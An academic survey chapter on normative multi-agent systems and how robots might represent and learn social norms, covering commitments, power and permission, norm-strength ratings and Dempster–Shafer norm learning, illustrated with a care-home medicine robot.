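Singh (2025), in *Norms and Organizations*, calls formulas such as $Ov$ a zero-agent view of obligation and contrasts them with the older legal view, in which one party has a duty to another. Researchers on normative multi-agent systems, which are groups of software agents (and sometimes people) governed by explicit norms, mostly adopt the legal view. They also hold that an organisation's members must be free to break its norms, whereas early work assumed that every agent would obey.

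### Social laws for robots that always obey

Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, considered Stanford University's plan to put about a hundred mobile robots in a new building, with different members of the department programming them. A single programmer could not plan all their movements, and would have to start again whenever somebody added a robot. If the robots negotiated every time two of them were about to collide, they might spend nearly all their time negotiating. Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed social laws, such as "keep to the right of the path", that every programmer obeys and can assume the others obey.

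Formally, a social law is a set of pairs $(a,\varphi)$, each of which forbids action $a$ in any state where $\varphi$ is true. Rule 4 would be the pair (make a noise, a resident is asleep nearby). A plan is legal if it never selects a forbidden action. The law also affects what an agent can predict. Without traffic rules, a car that turns left might complete the turn or crash, but with rules in force, its planner can assume the car will complete the turn. A law is useful if every agent has a legal plan for getting between any two of the states that matter to it, whatever legal actions the other agents take.

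Such a law must forbid enough to prevent accidents while leaving agents able to reach their goals. The simplest traffic law in the paper makes all the robots on a square grid follow one winding loop through every square. They never collide, but on a ten-by-ten grid a robot might need 99 steps to reach the square just behind it. A looser law, for robots that can sense others one square away, sets up one-way lanes with priority rules at the junctions. If the grid is large relative to the number of robots, each robot uses almost as little energy as it would alone.

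These guarantees fail if anyone disobeys, and Shoham and Tennenholtz end by asking how vulnerable such a society would be to rogue agents. Tennenholtz (1998) points out that if different designers build the agents, some designers might consider it irrational to have their agents follow a given law. For example, the maker of the care home's cleaning robot has little reason to make it give way to the medicine robot if that means cleaning fewer rooms.

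### Rules that members can break

In *Executable Specification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Artikis and Sergot call such groups "open". Outsiders cannot inspect how a member works, members need not share a goal, and nobody can predict how they will interact. Some members will break the rules, by accident or on purpose, so the specification has to cover what happens after a violation as well as what ought to happen.

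Regimentation makes violations impossible, while enforcement detects and penalises them. Singh, Arrott and colleagues, in *The Uses of Norms*, describe how software can do either. A guard checks each action beforehand and allows only compliant ones, whereas a monitor detects violations afterwards and refers them to the organisation. In the care home, a medicine drawer that unlocks only at the right bedside is an example of regimentation. The manager can enforce norms by reading a log every morning and penalising whoever broke a rule.

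Singh argues for enforcement with an example from car insurance. An insurer must approve any replacement part that costs over $500. Software could block the order until the approval arrives, but a mechanic with an urgent repair would then have to wait. If the requirement is a norm, the mechanic can order the part and answer for it later. In his earlier paper, Singh imagines a marine researcher who reports a hidden algae bloom to the press without her collaborators' agreement. The organisation absolves her of the violation because she was protecting public health. Haynes, Luck and colleagues, in *Engineering the emergence of norms*, add that a designer may not have the resources to watch every agent, and that rigid control can keep agents from solving unforeseen problems.

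These are good reasons not to regiment people, though they apply less well to a robot. The mechanic may know something the insurer does not, but the home gains very little from its robot's freedom to hand out the wrong pills, and no sanction will undo an overdose. Singh and colleagues accept that guards can work where a participant is not autonomous. Singh also combines the two methods, blocking unauthorised actions inside the system and relying on prohibitions and sanctions for what members do outside it. A sensible home would probably lock the drawer and leave the loudspeaker working. A later section covers experiments on whether sanctions affect AI agents.

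### Power, permission and physical ability

An organisation also needs constitutive norms, which have the form "X counts as Y in context C". Sileno, Pascucci and Markovich, in *Allowed, or enabled, that is the question*, mention a department in which a secretary's signature counts as the employer's. In the home, a resident who presses the green button on the robot's screen might count as having accepted her medicine. An engineer who presses the same button in the manufacturer's workshop would not count as having accepted medicine, because the context is different.

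Rules like these give people institutional power, which is the ability to change who owes what to whom by performing an act that the institution recognises. Artikis and Sergot use an example from Makinson to show that this power differs from both permission and physical ability. A church forbids its priest to marry two people of different religions unless they promise to raise their children in the church's faith. If he marries them without the promise, the marriage is valid because he had the power to marry them, but the church may punish him because he lacked permission. If he is too ill to hold the ceremony, he still has the power but lacks the physical ability.

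According to Sileno and colleagues, computer systems generally treat power and permission as the same thing. In an example from Singh that shows the difference, a system administrator has the power to admit new members by creating accounts, but is not permitted to do so without approval from the membership department. If she does it anyway, the account works until somebody revokes it, and she may face a sanction. Similarly, suppose the night nurse's login can change a dose, although only the doctor is permitted to decide one. If the nurse changes a dose, the new figure appears on the chart and the robot will act on it. A model that represents permission but not power would have to treat the change either as permitted or as if it had never happened, and both would be wrong.

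### Five kinds of directed norm

Singh builds these ideas into a single format with five parts. The subject is the party the norm focuses on, and the object is the party on the other side. The context is the organisation in which the norm arises. The antecedent is the condition that brings the norm into force, and the consequent is what the subject or object then does, may do or must not do. Five types of norm share this format:

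| Type | Example in the care home | What violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The robot commits to the nurse to finish the round by nine if she loads its tray by eight. | She loads the tray, and the robot does not finish. |
| Authorisation | A resident authorises the robot to enter if she has answered its knock. | It enters without an answer. |
| Prohibition | The manager forbids the robot to open the drug cupboard if no nurse is present. | It opens the cupboard with no nurse there. |
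| Power | The manager empowers the nurse to cancel a round by saying so. | She says so, and the round is still on. |
| Sanction | The manager will take the robot off the round if it opens the cupboard unattended. | Nothing does. |

The last row follows from how Singh defines violations. A manager who does not act on the cupboard incident has violated no norm, unless she had also committed to someone that she would.

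Commitments and prohibitions resemble the obligations and prohibitions of deontic logic, but they also include the parties and the organisation. Members acquire most of their norms by taking on a role, such as night nurse, which has entry requirements, privileges and liabilities. They can then negotiate further norms among themselves.

### The life of one commitment

Singh writes a commitment as $C(\text{debtor},\text{creditor},\text{antecedent},\text{consequent})$. The one in the first row of the table is therefore

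$$c_1 = C(\text{robot},\ \text{nurse},\ \text{tray loaded by eight},\ \text{round finished by nine})$$

It might go through the following stages in an evening:

1. At seven, the robot sends the nurse a message that creates $c_1$. The commitment is active but conditional, so the robot does not yet owe her a round.
2. At ten to eight, the nurse loads the tray. The antecedent is now true, and the commitment becomes $C(\text{robot},\text{nurse},\top,\text{round finished by nine})$, which has no condition left to meet. Singh calls this step detaching.
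3. If the robot finishes by nine, it has satisfied the commitment.
4. If nine o'clock passes and it has not finished, it has violated the commitment.

If nobody loads the tray by eight, the commitment expires and the robot has done nothing wrong. The parties can also change the commitment. The robot can cancel it, at the risk of a sanction, or delegate it to another robot, though it may still be responsible if that robot fails. The nurse can release the robot, or assign her claim to the colleague who takes over her shift.

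Since each party works out the state of the commitment from the messages it has sent and received, the two can disagree. Suppose the robot sends a cancellation just as the nurse reports that she has loaded the tray. The robot concludes that it owes nothing, while the nurse concludes that the round is now due and plans her evening accordingly. Singh calls this misalignment and wants agents to process messages in ways that provably avoid it. The two are misaligned only if the nurse expects a round that the robot does not conclude it owes. If the robot concludes that it owes a round the nurse does not expect, they still count as aligned, since nobody is relying on something that will not happen.

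### Who answers for late medicine

Suppose that the home has these five commitments among its robot, nurse, residents and manager:

| Who owes it | To whom | If | Then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Manager | a round is due | she loads the tray by eight |
| Robot | Nurse | she loads the tray by eight | it finishes the round by nine |
| Robot | Nurse | it cannot reach a room | it reports the room to her at once |
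| Nurse | Resident | the robot reports her room | she brings the medicine herself |
| Manager | Resident | the resident complains | the manager looks into it within a day |

At half past nine, the resident in room 7 still has no medicine. If the nurse never loaded the tray, the robot's commitment has expired and the nurse is accountable to the manager. If she loaded it but the robot's battery went flat and the robot reported the room as missed, the robot has violated its commitment to finish, and the nurse owes the resident a visit. If she does not come, the resident has a claim against her.

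The worst case is a robot that stops without reporting anything. It has violated two commitments to the nurse, but it never owed the resident anything. The nurse does not owe the resident a visit either, because no report arrived. The resident's only claim is against the manager, who has a day to investigate, which is too long to wait for heart medicine.

A designer who draws the network before the robot starts work can find this gap and close it. Singh allows one norm to refer to the state of another, so the manager could add

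$$C(\text{manager},\ \text{resident},\ \text{violated}(c_1),\ \text{medicine by half past nine})$$

This gives the resident a claim whether or not the robot reports its failure, although someone must still notice that the round is unfinished.

It is less clear what it means for a robot to "answer" to a nurse. In Singh's model, an agent is software that represents a principal, a person or organisation that also exists outside the system. The robot's commitments would then belong to the home or to the robot's supplier. Sanctions also make more sense when they apply to the principal. Singh describes the threat of expulsion as an organisation's main hold over its members, and a supplier has reason to care about losing a contract, whereas a robot may have no reason to care about being put in storage. The network should therefore record whose agent the robot is, because otherwise a complaint may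 never reach the principal.

### A proposal for software teams

Dam, Mahala and colleagues want to organise teams of programmers and AI agents in this way (*Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams*, 2025). They imagine a team in 2035 with a few human developers and tens or hundreds of agents that write, test and review code. Each agent would combine a language model with explicit beliefs, goals, plans and memory.

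A component called the normative reasoner would check an agent's behaviour at three points. It would reject or revise a goal that conflicts with a norm, such as storing private data that users type in. It would filter out forbidden plans, such as writing a secret access key directly into the code. It would also watch for accidental violations while the agent works. For example, if a badly configured program logged users' internet addresses, the agent would delete them.

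The team would coordinate through commitments. For example, the testing agent commits to providing the coding agent with test results once the coding agent has submitted its changes. A violation would trigger a new commitment, such as passing the job to a human reviewer. Dam and colleagues argue that this would save developers from scripting every workflow and possible failure in advance.

People would make commitments in ordinary language. If the human team lead tells the coding agent that she will review its changes within 24 hours, the agent turns this into a formal commitment from her to itself. This is convenient but risky, because the creditor's software writes the terms of the debtor's promise. Singh calls a commitment that a creditor creates on a debtor's behalf "delusional" and tells agents to ignore it. The team lead's case is less serious because she did say she would review the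 changes, but she should at least see and confirm the formal version before anyone holds her to it.

The proposal also uses the term "subject" differently from Singh's scheme. In Singh's commitments, the subject is the party that owes something. In one obligation given by Dam and colleagues, the subject is the coding agent, which expects the testing agent to check for privacy leaks. A program that mixed the two conventions would attribute violations to the wrong agent.

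Dam and colleagues have built the core parts of individual agents, but the norms between agents, the commitments and the user studies are still planned. They intend to have professional developers work with the agents on tasks such as code review and then rate in a questionnaire how useful and easy to use the agents are. This could show whether developers would accept such agents, but testing whether the commitments help would also require a comparison with teams that work without them.

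### Duties that outlast the ability to fulfil them

A network of commitments can be complete and still assign a duty to someone who cannot carry it out. Marino, Sileno and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability*, offer a way to find such cases before a system goes into use. They also worry about the opposite problem, in which AI agents combine permitted tools to get past boundaries their designers intended. They cite a July 2026 security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

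Their model has two layers. The operational layer describes what agents can physically do. It is a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens stand for resources and conditions, and an action is possible only when the tokens it needs are present. The institutional layer lists the powers and duties that each agent currently has. An action can change both layers. For each agent $a$ and action $t$, the layers are aligned if two conditions hold:

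- **Legitimacy:** if $a$ can do $t$ now, then $a$ has a power that covers $t$.
- **Groundedness:** if $a$ has a power or duty to do $t$, then there is still some possible course of events in which $a$ can do it.

In the paper's example, an owner leaves goods with a broker to sell. If the broker goes bankrupt before selling them, it loses the power to sell but still has the goods and can sell them in practice, which violates legitimacy. If a creditor seizes the goods after the owner has told the broker to sell, the broker still has a duty to sell goods it no longer has, which violates groundedness. Both problems depend on the order of events, so Marino and colleagues check every combination of physical state, powers and duties that the agents' actions can produce.

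They also prove that a designer has to change the process itself to remove an ability that no power covers, and change the rules to remove a duty that nobody can fulfil. Rules in their model never physically block an action, so changing them cannot change what agents are able to do. For example, if the manager takes a faulty robot off the round but its drawer still opens, somebody has to lock the drawer, because editing the rota will not keep it shut. If the robot's battery is flat, the rules should end its duty to visit.

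The drawer lock is a form of regimentation, though agents in this model can still neglect their duties. I would worry more about the flat battery.

Ending the robot's duty aligns the two layers but leaves the resident without her medicine. Marino and colleagues allow only repairs that remove powers, duties or abilities, so giving the nurse a new duty would need a separate justification. They ask the designer to list outcomes that a repair must preserve, but each outcome needs to occur in at least one possible course of events, not all of them, so a home where the resident gets her medicine only when the battery lasts would pass.

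Marino and colleagues did not test the framework with people either. Their paper contains proofs and one worked example, which they repaired by hand. They leave automatic repair to future work.

### Who writes the norms

All of these systems need someone to write the norms down. Haynes and colleagues warn that designing norms explicitly can be extremely hard, citing Shoham and Tennenholtz's proof that finding a useful social law is NP-complete. No fast general method is known for problems of this kind. Shoham and Tennenholtz argue that a designer has to solve the problem only once, before the robots start, and that it becomes much easier if each part of an agent depends on only a few laws. But they assume the designer starts with a full list of states, actions and candidate laws, which nobody has for a care home.

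Writing norms down has advantages, and in medicine it seems well worth the effort. According to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, as summarised by Haynes and colleagues, people in a society with only unwritten norms disagree about what the norms require, cannot change them deliberately, and punish violations haphazardly. A legal system addresses these problems by settling which rules are official, who may change them, and who judges violations.

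The designer also doesn't need to foresee everything. Singh lets members negotiate new norms as they go, and Dam and colleagues suggest extracting the first norms from existing policies and having people help write the rest. Some evidence suggests that people can take part in this work. In *Desen*, Kafalı, Ajmeri and Singh (2019) compared ways of governing a hospital emergency, including specifications written by human participants. They used a simulation, so the comparison does not show how hospital staff would behave under those rules.

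These replies work best for norms that people could put in a contract, and Singh explicitly limits his model to norms with some contractual force. The medicine rota fits, but much of the home's etiquette does not. Suppose staff lower their voices in the corridor for a day after a resident dies. Nobody has promised to do this, and it is hard to say who the creditor would be. A new nurse would probably learn the norm from her colleagues within minutes, but a robot that had only its list of commitments would keep announcing its visits at its usual volume.

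## Norms as networks in people's minds

The staff who lower their voices after a death could explain the norm to a newcomer and would notice if she broke it. Psychologists call whatever lets people do this a norm representation. A group around the psychologist Bertram Malle and the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz wants to build something similar into robots. Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2015) proposed in *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents* that a robot collaborator or social partner must be able to learn, represent, activate and apply norms, and they sketched how people might do it.

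### The case for copying people

Malle and colleagues argued in 2019 that designers should find out how people represent norms before choosing how a machine will represent them. A machine that is to acquire human norms needs a format for storing them and an algorithm for learning them. If the format leaves out an important feature of human norms, such as the way they change from room to room, the machine will end up with rules that its human colleagues do not share.

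They also argue that a machine which has only learned to behave as people do cannot express what it has learned. It could report that silence was the best action at a bedside, but not whether silence was a norm, a habit or merely convenient. People walk upright, for example, though no norm requires it. The machine also could not recognise a conflict between two norms, because it would represent neither. A night nurse who finds the robot stopped at a bedside with a cup of medicine needs to know which norms conflicted.

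The argument about expression is the stronger of the two, but it only supports giving the machine explicit norms in terms that people understand, and deontic formulas could meet that need. It doesn't support storing or recalling norms the way people do. The argument about format supports that, but only for features that affect conduct. For example, if staff whisper in dark bedrooms and chat in lit ones, the robot should too, however its memory works, but it has no reason to be slow to remember what is forbidden just because people are.

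Much is still unknown about the mental processes that a designer would copy. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020) wrote in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* that there was no cognitive model of how humans represent, activate and learn norms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers still debate how the mechanisms behind normative cognition are causally structured.

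### Six properties of human norms

Malle and colleagues list six properties that a machine's norms should share with people's. Two are already familiar. Norms come in different kinds (obligations, prohibitions and permissions), and each has some prevalence in the community. A machine can seldom estimate prevalence just by watching people, so they propose that the designer supply a starting value, which the machine then revises by watching people and asking them questions.

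Norms also depend on context, which can include the room, the time of day, the event, the people present and their roles, and the machine's own role. They range from weakly to strongly demanded. When norms conflict, people consider how strongly each is demanded, because breaking a strongly demanded norm is worse. A later section covers how machines might do the same. Finally, the norms for a context have some structure, perhaps a network.

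The best evidence for graded demand comes from Malle, in *Graded Representations of Norm Strength*, who ran four online studies of English words. In the last one, 190 people imagined joining a new community and hearing somebody describe an action as, say, "expected" or "barred". They rated from 1 to 11 how strongly the community wanted people to do it, or tried to deter them. Malle then picked out words that people reliably told apart:

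| Obligation | Mean rating | Prohibition | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| suggested | 5.4 | frowned upon | 4.3 |
| encouraged | 6.3 | objectionable | 5.9 |
| called for | 7.3 | unacceptable | 7.3 |
| expected | 8.9 | barred | 9.5 |
| required | 10.3 | forbidden | 10.6 |

The earlier studies also found four or five levels with other selections of words, so the grades probably reflect more than the vocabulary. They give a machine more information than a ranking of rules does, but it can't do arithmetic with them yet. Malle leaves open whether the steps are equal, and whether a word keeps its strength when it describes different actions. A different group of people also rated each of the two lists. If the manager says that announcing visits is "expected" and noise near sleepers is "unacceptable", the robot should not decide to speak because 8.9 is higher than 7.3.

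### How a context calls up its norms

Malle and colleagues describe two ways an agent might bring the right norms to mind. It might first identify its context. A robot, for example, would gather clues such as a bed, a dimmed lamp and the time, conclude that it is probably in a bedroom at night, and activate the whole set of norms for that context. Alternatively, it might respond to single features without classifying the context. Closed eyes would activate "make no noise" and a closed door would activate "knock". The resulting set of norms would usually be right, because features that belong together tend to occur together.

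These models make different predictions when the features are unusual. Suppose a resident has dozed off in the lounge at three in the afternoon. A robot that classifies the room first might activate the norms for a lounge in the daytime and greet her. A robot that responds to closed eyes would keep quiet, but it would also keep quiet beside a resident who has closed her eyes to listen to the radio.

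A robot could combine the two. Malle and colleagues suggested that a few norms activated early could narrow down the context, which the machine could then use to work out what else to look for. They doubted that machines of the time could recognise contexts in general, since this often depends on who is doing what to whom. They therefore recommended starting in places with a limited number of contexts, such as a nursing home. The robot's designers could give it a list of reliable signs for each context.

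### What people list and accept in a library

*Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems* (Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments on how closely people tie norms to contexts. Participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In the first experiment, 100 people each saw four of eight pictures: a library, a cave, a beach, a boardroom, a jogging path, a restaurant, a public restroom and a vegetable harvest. They had a minute per picture to type every action that came to mind. One group listed what people are allowed to do there, another what they are not allowed to do, and a third what they are supposed to do.

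For the library, these were the permitted actions that people listed most often:

| Action | Average position in people's lists | Share who listed it |
|---|---|---|
| reading | 2.1 | 84% |
| studying | 1.8 | 68% |
| sitting | 3.1 | 47% |
| borrowing books | 4.4 | 47% |
| using computers | 5.3 | 32% |
| learning | 6.0 | 32% |
| being quiet | 7.5 | 32% |

This is considerable agreement for an open question, and people tended to give the most popular answers early. But the groups were small: with three questions and two sets of pictures, about 17 people answered each question about each scene. The library percentages fit a group of 19, in which 84% would be sixteen people and 32% would be six.

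In the second experiment, 360 people judged 14 actions for each picture. Seven were "local" actions, the ones people had listed most often for that scene. The other seven were "imported" from the lists for other scenes. For example, participants decided whether one may eat in the library (imported from the beach), run there (from the jogging path) or wash one's hands there (from the restroom). As before, each participant judged only one kind of norm.

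Those who judged permissions accepted 97.2% of local actions and 66.1% of imported ones, which others had named as permitted somewhere else. The figures were 99% and 43% for the library, and 99% and 75% for the jogging path. People also recognised many more permissions than they had listed. For example, only a third of the first group thought of using computers in the library, but nearly everyone accepts it when asked.

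The 66.1% matters as much as the 97.2%, because it means most permissions carried over to other scenes. Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle give figures for several individual actions in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*. Walking was not among the seven most common answers for the library, yet 91% of people said it was permitted there, so a robot that treated such a list as complete would wrongly rule out walking.

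### Two counts of the same overlap

The two papers give different figures for the share of permitted actions that were specific to one scene. Sarathy and colleagues report that only 5 of the 56 permitted actions (the top seven for each of the eight scenes) appeared in more than one scene, which suggests that 91% were specific to one. Their companion paper gives 84%.

Most of the difference seems to come from what they counted. An action that appears in two scenes takes up two of the 56 places. Walking, for example, made the top seven for both the cave and the jogging path, and talking for both the restaurant and the jogging path. Five such actions take up at least ten places, which leaves at most 46, or 82%. A figure of 84% corresponds to 47 places, so they still differ by one place, perhaps because somebody coded an answer differently.

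In *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations*, apparently a fuller report of the same experiments, Malle, Austerweil and colleagues (2021) count places explicitly. They analysed 119 people's lists and took the top ten norms for each scene instead of the top seven. Actions that appeared in only one scene filled 82.5% of the 80 places for permissions and 87.5% of the places for obligations, compared with 95% for obligations in the companion paper's top seven. Roughly five in six is therefore a fairer summary for permissions than "only 5 of 56".

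Even that depends heavily on the choice of scenes. A cave and a boardroom have little in common, but a care home's lounge, dining room and corridor share staff, residents and many rules, so we should expect more overlap. The remaining differences may be subtler and harder for a robot to learn.

### Prohibitions come to mind more slowly

The 2021 paper also compares the three kinds of norm. Participants listed an average of 6.4 obligations or 7.0 permissions per scene, but only 5.0 prohibitions. They agreed less about prohibitions, and only 48.8% of the top prohibitions were unique to one scene. The second experiment showed a similar difference in how often and how fast people answered yes:

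| Kind of norm | Accepted, local | Accepted, imported | Time to say yes, local | Time to say yes, imported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | 95% | 51% | 1,087 ms | 1,330 ms |
| Permission | 98% | 65% | 1,095 ms | 1,318 ms |
| Prohibition | 83% | 68% | 1,522 ms | 1,374 ms |

Malle and colleagues think that seeing a scene immediately activates its obligations and permissions in people's minds, so people confirm them quickly. People seem to look up a prohibition only when they consider the action it rules out. This would be efficient, since a person entering a library doesn't need to think of every crime prohibited there. The researchers could not readily explain why local prohibitions took longer than imported ones. In an ongoing replication with new scenes, the two were equally slow.

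The phrase "not allowed" may have slowed people down because negative phrases take longer to process. People answered questions with "forbidden" about a tenth of a second faster, but still much more slowly than any question about obligations or permissions. A larger follow-up study, with 120 people per kind of norm, used "forbidden" and again found that people listed fewer prohibitions and agreed on them less.

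The finding fits a design that Malle and colleagues suggested in 2019. Comparing every possible plan with every norm could take too much computation, so a machine might plan mainly from the obligations of its present context and ask someone about any goal not among them. This would suit the medicine robot as long as it also checked each step against its prohibitions first. A computer can search a few hundred prohibitions much faster than a person can recall one, so the robot's designers need not reproduce this human weakness.

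### Norms with an interval attached

The experiments give a machine many people's answers, some of which conflict. The machine has to turn these into norms while showing how much it still doesn't know. A single probability is not enough. If the robot gives a probability of 0.5 that it is allowed to talk in the corridor after eight, it could have asked a hundred people and found them evenly divided, or it could have asked nobody.

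Sarathy and colleagues use Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence that gives each claim two numbers. Its *belief* is the total weight of the evidence that supports it, and its *plausibility* is 1 minus the weight of the evidence against it. Evidence that neither supports nor contradicts the claim adds to plausibility but not to belief, so the two numbers form an interval. If the robot has asked nobody, the interval is $[0,1]$. If it has asked a hundred people who split evenly, the interval should be close to $[0.5,0.5]$.

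A belief-theoretic norm is a deontic operator with such an interval attached:

$$\mathbf{D}_C^{[\alpha,\beta]}\,A$$

Here $\mathbf{D}$ stands for "obligatory", "forbidden" or "permitted", $C$ is the context, $A$ is the action, $\alpha$ is the belief and $\beta$ is the plausibility. The centre of the interval shows how far people endorse the norm, and its width shows how much evidence is missing. In an illustration by Sarathy and colleagues, an agent's obligation to be quiet in a library has the interval $[0.9,1]$, so the agent is confident that the norm holds. An obligation to talk there has $[0,0.3]$, so the agent is fairly confident that there is no such norm. A prohibition on talking has $[0.3,0.6]$, so the agent is unsure whether that norm holds.

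This format does not record how strongly people demand a norm. If everyone in the home agrees that the robot should announce its visits, the interval will be near 1 whether they encourage it or require it. Malle and colleagues' 2019 paper restores this information by replacing the three operators with a number from 0 (prohibited) through 0.5 (permitted) to 1 (prescribed). But it uses the interval around that number to represent prevalence, so it cannot separately record that the robot has asked only two people so far. A robot would need to record separately how strongly people demand the norm, how many follow it, and how much evidence it has about either.

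### One update by hand

Suppose the robot wants to learn whether it may talk at normal volume in the corridor after eight. Call this permission $N$, and let $d$ be one person's set of answers. The published algorithm mixes the robot's previous belief with what the new answers support:

$$\mathrm{Bel}_{\text{new}}(N)=p_1\,\mathrm{Bel}_{\text{old}}(N)+p_2\,\mathrm{Bel}(N\mid d)$$

The weights $p_1$ and $p_2$ add up to 1, and plausibility follows the same rule. The last term is

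$$\mathrm{Bel}(N\mid d)=\frac{\mathrm{Bel}(N\cap d)}{\mathrm{Bel}(N\cap d)+\mathrm{Pl}(d\setminus N)}$$

The numerator is the support for $N$ within the new answers, and $\mathrm{Pl}(d\setminus N)$ is the plausibility of the part of those answers that goes against $N$. The fraction is 1 if the person clearly answers yes, because nothing goes against $N$, and 0 if she clearly answers no, because the numerator is 0. The matching formula for plausibility gives the same two values.

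Let $p_1=0.9$ and $p_2=0.1$, and let the robot start with no evidence, at $[0,1]$.

1. The nurse says yes. Belief becomes $0.9\times0+0.1\times1=0.1$, and plausibility becomes $0.9\times1+0.1\times1=1$. The interval is now $[0.1,1]$.
2. The cook says no. Belief becomes $0.9\times0.1+0.1\times0=0.09$, and plausibility becomes $0.9\times1+0.1\times0=0.9$. The interval is now $[0.09,0.9]$.

If the cook had answered first, the robot would have ended at $[0.1,0.91]$ instead. Later answers count slightly more, which helps when a home's norms are changing but hurts when the last few people the robot asked were unusual.

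Each answer multiplies the width by 0.9, whether people agree or not, so the width went from 1 to 0.9 to 0.81. The final width therefore shows only how much evidence has come in, although Sarathy and colleagues write that it reflects people's imperfect agreement. Their own results suggest that agreement doesn't affect it. Everyone said that reading was permitted in the library, and their simulated agent learned $[0.63,1.0]$. Only 42% said that talking was permitted, and the agent learned $[0.27,0.64]$. Both intervals are 0.37 wide. The centre starts at 0.5 and moves away gradually, so it ends near 0.5 when people are divided, and it reached only about 0.8 for reading even though approval was unanimous.

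In its first test, the algorithm processed 30 people's answers about the library and the jogging path. It learned separate values for the same action in different places, such as running, which people accepted on the path but not in the library. In the second test, described in the companion paper, two simulated agents moved from a library into a boardroom. One always knew where it was, while the other was unsure near the door and so counted what it observed there towards both places. The unsure agent learned the interval $[0.57,0.78]$ for talking in the library, which 42% of people allowed. Its interval was narrower than the other agent's but didn't contain the true value of 0.42. A robot that can't tell where the corridor ends and a bedroom begins might likewise become more confident of the wrong norm.

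### From watching people to listening to them

Both tests used survey answers instead of observed behaviour, which avoids the hardest part of learning by watching, inferring what people endorse from what they do. The algorithm would treat a person reading in a library as endorsing reading there, but it would also treat a student eating under a "no food" sign as endorsing eating there.

Malle and colleagues point out that when people obey a prohibition, there is usually nothing to observe. Common behaviour may also be just a shared preference, like taking milk in coffee. One sign of a norm is that people give something up to follow it, as they do when they queue. Another is that they all follow it in much the same way. To use such clues, a machine would have to infer people's goals and what they gave up, which no norm-learning algorithm did in 2019. Disapproval is another clue, and a later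 section covers how machines learn from it.

People can also tell the robot what the norms are. Olson, with his adviser Ken Forbus, developed a theory of learning from such testimony that also uses Dempster–Shafer theory. It sorts actions into obligatory, optional and forbidden, and a statement can cover more than one of these categories. "You needn't announce your visits" rules out an obligation but leaves open whether announcing is optional or forbidden, and the theory can give weight to those two categories together without dividing it between them. Each statement also has a reliability, the chance that the speaker believes what she says.

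For example, suppose a nurse who is alone with the robot tells it that it needn't announce visits after eight, and the robot gives her a reliability of 0.8. A care assistant says that it must, but the manager is listening, so the robot gives him 0.5. Dempster's rule for combining evidence multiplies the possibilities:

| Whose statement is reliable | Weight | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | a contradiction |
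| Only the nurse's | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | needn't announce |
| Only the assistant's | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 | must announce |
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 | nothing |

The rule discards the contradiction and rescales the remaining 0.6 to total 1. "Needn't announce" then has a belief of 0.67 and a plausibility of 0.83. The midpoint of that interval is 0.75, below the minimum of 0.9 that the theory requires for accepting a norm, so the robot should ask somebody else.

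Under the theory's safeguards, the order of the statements makes no difference, and hearing the same statement twice adds nothing. The robot also always keeps a little doubt about each speaker, so that nobody can overrule everyone else. A hearer judges a speaker's reliability by asking how often she would speak honestly in the speaker's position, but a new robot has no experience on which to base an answer.

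A larger problem is that the theory treats what one member believes as evidence of what the group believes, so a majority can look like a consensus even when members really disagree. Suppose six of ten people say "must" and four say "needn't", each with a reliability of 0.6. Dempster's rule gives "must" a belief of 0.86. With twenty people divided in the same proportion, the belief rises to 0.975, and the robot concludes that the home requires announcements even though 40% of its informants said otherwise. The simpler averaging by Sarathy and colleagues would give a value near 0.6, which describes the home better. Dempster's rule also assumes independent evidence, so it would count six nurses who repeat one instruction from the manager as six separate sources.

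An agent can learn what a group believes without adopting those beliefs itself. Olson's thesis therefore adds a moral reasoner to determine which norms are safe to adopt from other agents.

### What is known about the network

The idea that norms form a network rests on a hypothesis about memory, and neither learning method depends on it. Malle and colleagues add a demand value for each instruction to the network of linked instructions described earlier. They suppose that the network has a core of widely shared or important norms and a periphery of weaker ones. They also expect it to be a "small world", in which most norms connect to only a few others in tight clusters, but a few linking norms keep the paths between clusters short. In the care home, "make no noise" might be at the core of a bedroom cluster, while "knock before entering" might link the bedrooms to the manager's office.

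The researchers measured how many people listed each norm and how early they listed it. Norms that more people listed tended to come earlier, with a correlation of −0.26, which accounts for about 7% of the variation. The researchers also drew a network of the obligations that people listed for the library, with larger circles for more common answers. The 2019 paper calls the share of people who thought of a norm within a minute its prevalence, which is different from the share who follow it.

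A core in the network of norms would explain why popular norms come to mind first, but so would the simpler idea that familiar things come to mind first. In 2021, Malle and colleagues acknowledged that, apart from this correlation between a norm's popularity and how early it comes to mind, they had no direct evidence of how people organise norms. They did not know whether norms are linked in memory or come to mind together because the same features trigger them. If shared features are the only cause, a diagram of the links might still predict which norms come to mind together, but the links would not exist in people's minds.

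To find out, researchers would need to change one norm and see whether others change with it. Sparkman and Weber (2023) ask a similar question in *Beyond the single norm*: does changing people's beliefs about the prevalence of one behaviour also change their views of related behaviours? But their networks connect beliefs about prevalence, and these might be linked even if the instructions that a library brings to mind are not.

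The lists also may not all contain norms. People might list reading as "allowed" in a library just because that is what people do there. The follow-up study checked this for obligations by asking other people simply what came to mind. For the restaurant, only one of the ten most common obligations matched a common association. This supports the results for obligations, but the paper reports no such check for permissions, which supplied the library figures and the data for the learning algorithm.

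The participants were online workers, most of the first group were white, and the eight scenes were all public places. No resident or nurse took part. These limits don't cast doubt on the basic finding, since it would be surprising if people had the same norms for a beach and a boardroom. But they leave open how well the numbers apply to a place where people know one another and remember what happened yesterday. A photograph of the home's corridor, for example, would not show that a resident had died the day before.

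## Norms as patterns held in place by expectation and sanction

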